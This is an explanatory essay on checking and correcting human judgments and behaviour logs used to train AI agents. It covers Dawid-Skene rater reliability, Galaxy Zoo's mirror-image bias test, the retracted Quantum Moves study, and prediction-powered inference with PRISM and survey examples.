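The Tribunal had 100 or more reviewers on each case, so their independent mistakes would have mostly cancelled out, and nearly all the remaining error would have come from mistakes they shared. The SIMA Team collects five ratings of each video because raters don't always agree on whether the agent did what it was told. With only five ratings, independent and shared mistakes both still matter.

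A simple majority also gives a careless judge the same vote as a good one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's reliability, even when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with the majority vote on each clip as a first guess at the truth, then repeats two steps.

The first step estimates each judge's error rates. Let T_i(k) be the current probability that the true label of clip i is k. The chance that judge j answers v when the truth is k is then

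e_j(v | k) = (sum of T_i(k) over clips where j answered v) / (sum of T_i(k) over all clips j judged)

The second step uses these rates to update the probable truth about each clip:

T_i(k) ∝ p(k) × Π e_j(v_ij | k)

Here p(k) is the share of all clips with true label k, and v_ij is judge j's answer for clip i. The product runs over everyone who judged the clip. The method also re-estimates p(k) in each round, and the two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing.

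The method can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose Ana is right about cheating 95 percent of the time, Ben and Cal are each right 60 percent of the time, and half of all clips show a cheat. If Ana thinks a player cheated while Ben and Cal think the player was honest, the odds that the player cheated are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 8.4 to 1, a probability of about 89 percent.

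The method can discover Ana's skill without an answer key by comparing how often she, Ben and Cal agree. Ana agrees with each of the others on 59 percent of clips, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 52 percent. If their mistakes are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is usually right and the other two are often guessing.

That explanation fails if Ben and Cal learned to spot cheats from the same bad video. They would then agree with each other more often than with Ana, and the method would count their shared mistake as skill and rate her lower.

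### Galaxies in a mirror

Volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, a website that opened in 2007, made a famous shared mistake. They sorted pictures of galaxies by shape and, for spirals, recorded which way the arms turned. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of nearly a million galaxies, and they reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones. A real excess would have been a remarkable discovery, because astronomers expect the universe to have no preferred direction.

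To check, the astronomers showed volunteers mirror images of some of the galaxies. Mirroring turns every anticlockwise spiral into a clockwise one, so a real excess of anticlockwise spirals should have become an excess of clockwise ones. Volunteers still saw more anticlockwise spirals, which meant that the excess came from the people or the website. After correcting for this bias, the astronomers found no significant preference for either direction in about 37,000 spirals.

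Comparing the labels for original and mirrored images gives an estimate of such a bias. If a is the true share of anticlockwise spirals and b is the amount by which volunteers overreport them, the reported share is a + b in the original images and 1 − a + b in the mirrored ones. These add up to 1 + 2b, so b is half the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. If volunteers called 52 percent of spirals anticlockwise in both sets, the bias would be 2 percentage points and the true share 50 percent.

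The mirror worked because the astronomers knew exactly how it should change the right answer. Thaw's developer could do something similar by showing two groups of judges the same theft, giving the thief a foreign-sounding name for one group and a familiar name for the other. The name makes no difference to what happened, so any difference between the verdicts would be bias. A test that changed the victim from a veteran to a beginner would be harder to interpret, because judges who became stricter might be biased toward beginners or might sincerely believe that robbing a beginner is worse.

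### When the judges disagree about right and wrong

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every clip has one true label and that any other label is an error. This suits spirals and cheating but can give badly wrong results for conduct.

Suppose that 70 veterans and 30 beginners judge a set of clips from Thaw. All 100 condemn players who use cheating software, but the veterans all consider robbing a sleeper fair and the beginners all consider it unfair. The method starts from the majority, so it labels robbing sleepers as fair, rates the beginners as unreliable judges of fair play, and gives their votes less weight from then on. Yet the beginners may have understood the clips and objected to what they saw.

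Judges sometimes disagree only because one of them clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention. The developer can check for this by showing people the same clip again a few weeks later. If many of them change their answers, their votes are mostly noise, but two groups that keep giving opposite answers probably have different standards. Other disagreements will turn out to be about facts. If veterans and beginners agree once they learn that P650 had robbed P417 the week before, they had the same standards and had guessed differently about what came before the theft.

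It is better to store every vote than only the winning label, and to record how long each judge has played and what they were shown. A model can then learn to predict how each group of judges would vote, which is not possible later if only the winning label was kept. Someone still has to decide which group's standards the agent should follow, but keeping only the winning label can let a majority of veterans make that decision without anyone noticing. Nobody can say with authority whether a theft was fair, whereas senders in Diplomacy could mark their own lies because they knew what they meant to do.

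### Quantum Moves and the opponent that was too weak

Some games use a formula to score every attempt, so no one has to judge the players. Researchers can still misjudge how well people did by choosing the wrong comparison. In Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University in Denmark, players use a movable trap to fetch an atom, shown as a sloshing liquid, and carry it to a target as fast as they can without spilling it. The laws of quantum physics determine the score, so the game can test ways of moving real atoms with laser light.

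In 2016 the game's creators reported in *Nature* that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". They also reported that using a computer to refine the players' solutions worked better than established methods. The study became a popular example of human intuition outdoing machines.

Two years later the physicist Dries Sels showed that a simple algorithm did better than every player. It started from a random path, made small changes and kept those that improved the score. In 2020 the authors retracted the paper because an error in their code had made the algorithm they had compared with the players perform worse than it should have. The players' scores were correct.

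To compare players fairly with an algorithm, researchers should first check that their algorithm works on problems whose answers they already know. They should then try several well-established methods, ideally with help from people who specialize in them. If a computer refines the players' solutions, it should refine random starting points in the same way, so that the researchers don't credit the players with improvements the computer made.

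People and programs also need a similar number of attempts for a fair comparison. If every attempt by either has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an excellent solution, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, but 100 attempts have a less than 10 percent chance of doing so. A researcher who compared the best of 10,000 human games with the best of 100 program runs would probably conclude that people were better, even though the two were equally good.

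The Aarhus group later tested a new version of the game, Quantum Moves 2, against several standard methods on three problems. Players, who could now run an optimizer on their own devices, did about as well as the best of those methods. Their solutions, when refined further on a computer cluster, were the only starting points that led to nearly optimal results on all three problems.

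## Checking a log against a small reference sample

Unlike attempts in Quantum Moves, the way Thaw's players treat strangers can't be scored with a formula. The developer can still check the log by watching a small reference sample of people chosen for the purpose. They should come from the population the developer wants to learn about and face the situations that matter. A sample of a few hundred people is too small to train an agent, and the log's millions of lines come from self-selected players, but a statistical method can combine the two.

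### Predicting first, then correcting

Suppose the developer wants to know how often adults in general would share when they meet a stranger who is awake in Thaw. The developer picks 400 adults at random, pays each a flat fee for an evening's play, and records what each does at one such meeting. For now, assume that everyone invited accepts.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts by training a predictor on the log. Given a situation, such as how much food and fuel each character holds, the predictor estimates the probability that a player will share. The developer then applies it to a large file of target situations, in which nobody has to play, and averages the results. Finally, the developer applies the predictor to the 400 people's meetings, compares the predictions with what they did, and adds the average error:

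estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))

Here f is the prediction. The first sum is over the N target situations, and the second is over the n people in the reference sample. The outcome y is 1 if the person shared and 0 if not.

If the predictions average 80 percent, and the 400 people share 12 points less often than predicted, the corrected estimate is 68 percent.

The correction works because a consistent error enters the formula twice, with opposite signs. If training on data from Thaw's players makes the predictor overestimate sharing by 12 points, the first term is 12 points too high and the second subtracts those 12 points. Unlike post-stratification, PPI doesn't require the developer to know which traits separate players from other people.

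*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, this method is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Developers can use the older literature's extensive advice on how to draw the reference sample.

### How much the log adds

With a large file of target situations, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 people. The margin of error is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and n is the number of people. If s is 0.466, the margin is 4.6 points.

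The corrected estimate is no more precise than one that ignores the log. When 68 percent of people share, the standard deviation of their choices is √(0.68 × 0.32), which is also 0.466, so the 400 people alone would give 68 percent with the same margin. A predictor that gives "80 percent" for every meeting produces this result, because the correction removes its bias but the predictor still doesn't distinguish people who share from those who don't.

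If a better predictor reduced s to 0.30, the margin would fall to 2.9 points, the same as a sample of about 965 people would give without the log. But this would take a very good predictor, one that sorts the meetings into groups in which roughly nine people in ten do the same thing.

Evidence from surveys suggests smaller gains. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 opinions and health outcomes from two large American surveys, with a census file supplying the target population. They measure the gain by the effective sample size, n/(1 − R²), where n is the number of people sampled and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor accounts for. Predictors trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 percent, and language models added less. In Thaw, a gain of that size would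 reduce the margin from 4.6 points to 4.3 or 4.4. The better predictor above would need an R² of 0.59. For comparison, Wei and Zhu cite a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at 15. The best R² for any outcome was about 0.23.

Behavior in Thaw might be easier to predict, since a starving character has an obvious reason to steal. However, the predictor can use only facts that are available for the log, the reference sample and the target situations alike. How a player behaved last week may be the best evidence in the log of what they will do tonight, but there is no such record for people who have never played Thaw. Age might help too, if the server recorded it.

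A poor predictor can make the estimate worse. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task after grading a tenth of the questions. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points using the graded answers alone. PPI reduced this to 7.4 when the predictions were based on how difficult each question had been for earlier models, but increased it to 10.6 when they came from a specialist model.

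A refinement called PPI++ guards against this by multiplying every prediction by a number c, usually between 0 and 1. The estimate can then be written as

sample average + c × (average prediction for the target − average prediction for the sample)

Setting c to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the log. The data determine c, which moves toward zero when the predictions are useless. In Kawano and colleagues' test, an equivalent adjustment reduced the error with the specialist model to 8.0 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the predictions' correlation with the outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.05 for 400 people and 0.19 for 30.

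Correcting the average also doesn't fix a predictor trained on a skewed log. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), models that learned to predict Germans' votes from a narrow group, such as students, became less accurate for the whole survey sample. When the training group was 2 percent of the participants, a general language model with no training on the survey was more accurate than all of these models.

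### What the method assumes

Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the original version of PPI, the first being that the reference sample and the target cases come from the same population. The log can come from a different one because it is used only to train the predictor. If the developer invites extra people over 65, the method can still work, provided that everyone had a known chance of selection and the developer weights the answers accordingly.

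The second assumption is that the predictor was not trained on the reference data. If some of the 400 already play Thaw, the developer should remove their sessions from the log before training. Otherwise the predictor may be unusually accurate for those people, and the correction will be too small. A developer who needs to train on the reference sample can split it into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

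The third assumption is that every case includes all the facts the predictor uses. Song and colleagues point out that the data can do little to confirm the first two, so the developer has to rely on the study's design.

The invitation to play Thaw shows how the first can fail. Suppose only half of the people invited accept, and 68 percent of them share, while 76 percent of those who refused would have shared. The true figure is then 72 percent, but if the predictor doesn't account for this difference, the estimate stays at 68. The weak predictor's margin of 4.6 points still includes the true figure. The strong predictor narrows the margin to 2.9 points, which excludes it, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

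### What collecting a reference sample involves

*The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the work involved in building a dataset of people's opinions about chatbot answers. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid tasks. Participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held conversations in which up to four models answered their opening message. They rated each answer on a 100-point scale and continued with the model they liked best, rating two new answers at every turn.

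The researchers asked participants to divide their conversations among ordinary tasks, questions about values, and controversial subjects. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so participants' pay totalled roughly £16,000, excluding the cost of the platform, the models and two rounds of piloting. Collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. An ethics board approved the study, every participant gave informed consent, and the released data link each rating to a pseudonymous profile.

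Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in Britain and the United States that matched the census on some characteristics. They don't claim that these samples fully represent either country, because the samples are small and include only people who do paid work online. That caution is sensible, because similar matching did not prevent the bias that Chooi found in the 2024 election survey.

PRISM participants also chose their own topics, so two groups may rate a model differently because they have different tastes or because they asked it about different things. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by drawing everyone's material from one set of 1,761 prompts and answers about gender. Among its 1,095 American and German participants, men still tended to find the answers less toxic than women did. Models trained on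 women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. A fixed set makes groups easier to compare, but it covers only the situations the researchers thought of.

### Testing the correction on PRISM

Kawano and colleagues used PRISM to test what happens when a reference sample is not random. They treated its ratings as a complete population, so they knew the true averages, and then drew samples in which rejected answers were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones. Participants had rated chosen answers 81.7 points on average and rejected ones 54.1, so the samples made people seem less satisfied than they were.

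Larger samples did not reduce the bias, as Meng's formula would predict, even though the correlation between an answer's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03 in size. The 95 percent intervals missed the true value far more than 5 percent of the time. PPI could not correct this because it estimated the predictor's errors from the same unbalanced sample. The predictor, a small language model that guessed each rating, scored chosen answers only about 5 points above rejected ones, while participants put them about 28 points apart, so its predictions barely reflected the imbalance.

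The researchers also drew random samples, each containing a tenth of the ratings, and estimated average satisfaction for different kinds of conversation. The language model had scored all 68,371 answers for about six dollars. Using its scores with the tuned correction reduced the typical error from 2.51 to 2.42 points, about as much as collecting 7 percent more ratings would have.

Adding three facts about each answer (its length, whether it replied to the opening message, and whether the participant had chosen it) reduced the error to 2.15, about as much as collecting a third more ratings would have. The last fact probably helped most, given the large gap between chosen and rejected answers. This is encouraging for game logs, which also record choices. But PRISM's choices and ratings came from the same people, minutes apart, while Thaw's log would have to predict the behavior of people who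 had never played.

### Volunteers and recruited samples

Projects that collect opinions about AI have mostly dealt with unrepresentative groups of volunteers by recruiting different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that volunteer projects may attract too many researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialized countries, and that some developers respond by seeking out underrepresented groups. This gives a predictor more varied examples to learn from, but it creates a reference sample only if the developer also knows how likely each person was to be included.

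Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, offer an alternative to Chatbot Arena, a site where anonymous volunteers compare chatbots. They paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, and post-stratified the results to the census. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A site with mostly young voters could therefore produce a misleading ranking, even if every vote was sincere. (All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, and those participants had also chosen to join a platform.)

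PPI would let a developer keep the volunteers' votes. The developer could train a predictor on them, apply it to conversations typical of the wider public, and correct the result using a few thousand votes from a random sample. If age made as much difference as it did in the study by Petrova and colleagues, the developer would want enough older people in the sample to correct the result for their group separately.

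### What no correction supplies

A reference sample can't reveal a preference for something the game doesn't allow, because its members face the same forced choice as the old players. The developer could add a button for trading and let the sample use it. But the log contains no trades, so a predictor trained on it would give trading a probability of zero. The estimate would then be whatever share of the 400 traded, with no contribution from the log.

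Groups that never played cause a similar problem. Suppose 80 of the 400 people are over 65, and hardly anyone that age appears in the log. The predictor might overestimate sharing by 28 points for them and by 8 points for everyone else, an average of 12. Subtracting 12 points from every prediction would give the right overall figure, 68 percent, but would leave the older group's figure 16 points too high and everyone else's 4 points too low. Correcting the older group separately would fix the bias, but with only 80 people the margin of error could be about 10 points. People who would refuse to play under any circumstances are missing from both sources.

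The corrected figure is also only an average. An agent that learned from the log by behavior cloning will still share 80 percent of the time, even after the developer corrects the average. The developer can compare the agent with the 68 percent figure, or adjust the training weights until the agent matches it, but many agents that behave differently could match the same figure. PPI can correct more complicated quantities, such as regression coefficients, although Wei and Zhu generally found smaller gains for these than for averages.

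The method also can't determine whose behavior should count. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that when the labeled and unlabeled cases differ, one might want to describe any of several populations, each with its own correct answer. In Thaw, 80 percent may be right for current players and 68 percent for adults in general. The first figure is more useful for designing a character in the game, while the second is a better starting point for an assistant used by the public. Someone might also argue that beginners should count for more, because they lose the most when others steal.

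The choice can affect people who had no part in it. Kirk and colleagues let one group at a time pick its favorite chatbot, then calculated how satisfied everyone else would be with that model. Larger and more representative groups chose models that worked better for the population, especially for minorities. This is a good reason to ask a broad sample, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a small benefit to many people against a large loss to a few.

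### Records a usable log needs

A developer can choose a suitable reference sample, and judge whether the log will help, only if the log includes some information about how it came about:

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Game version | The reference sample should play under the same rules, or the correction will mix a change in the rules with a difference between people. |
| Date and time of each session | Strategies and norms change even between versions, so the developer needs to know how old the predictor's examples are. |
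| Recruitment, including invitations and refusals | These show which people had a chance to take part, and how much nonresponse could distort the result. |
| Ranks, prizes and payments in force | Players may have acted differently to earn them, and the sample may face other rewards. |
| Suspected bots, cheating and shared accounts | The predictor should learn from people. A flag is better than deletion, because some suspicions turn out to be wrong. |
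| Consent, with its date and any withdrawal | The developer needs to know which lines it may use and for what purpose, and whether those who opted out played differently. |
| A pseudonymous player number | The developer can then remove members of the reference sample from the training data and avoid counting one devoted player as thousands of people. |

The developer needs the same records for the reference sample. If its members were paid and the log's players were not, the 12-point correction includes any effect of payment, which the developer can't separate from the difference between players and other adults. The developer could estimate that effect by paying a random group of existing players the same flat fee and seeing whether they start to share less.

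These facts are much easier to record at the time than to reconstruct later. After a year, Thaw's owner could probably still find out which version was running on 14 March, but perhaps not which players had seen a prize offer that week.
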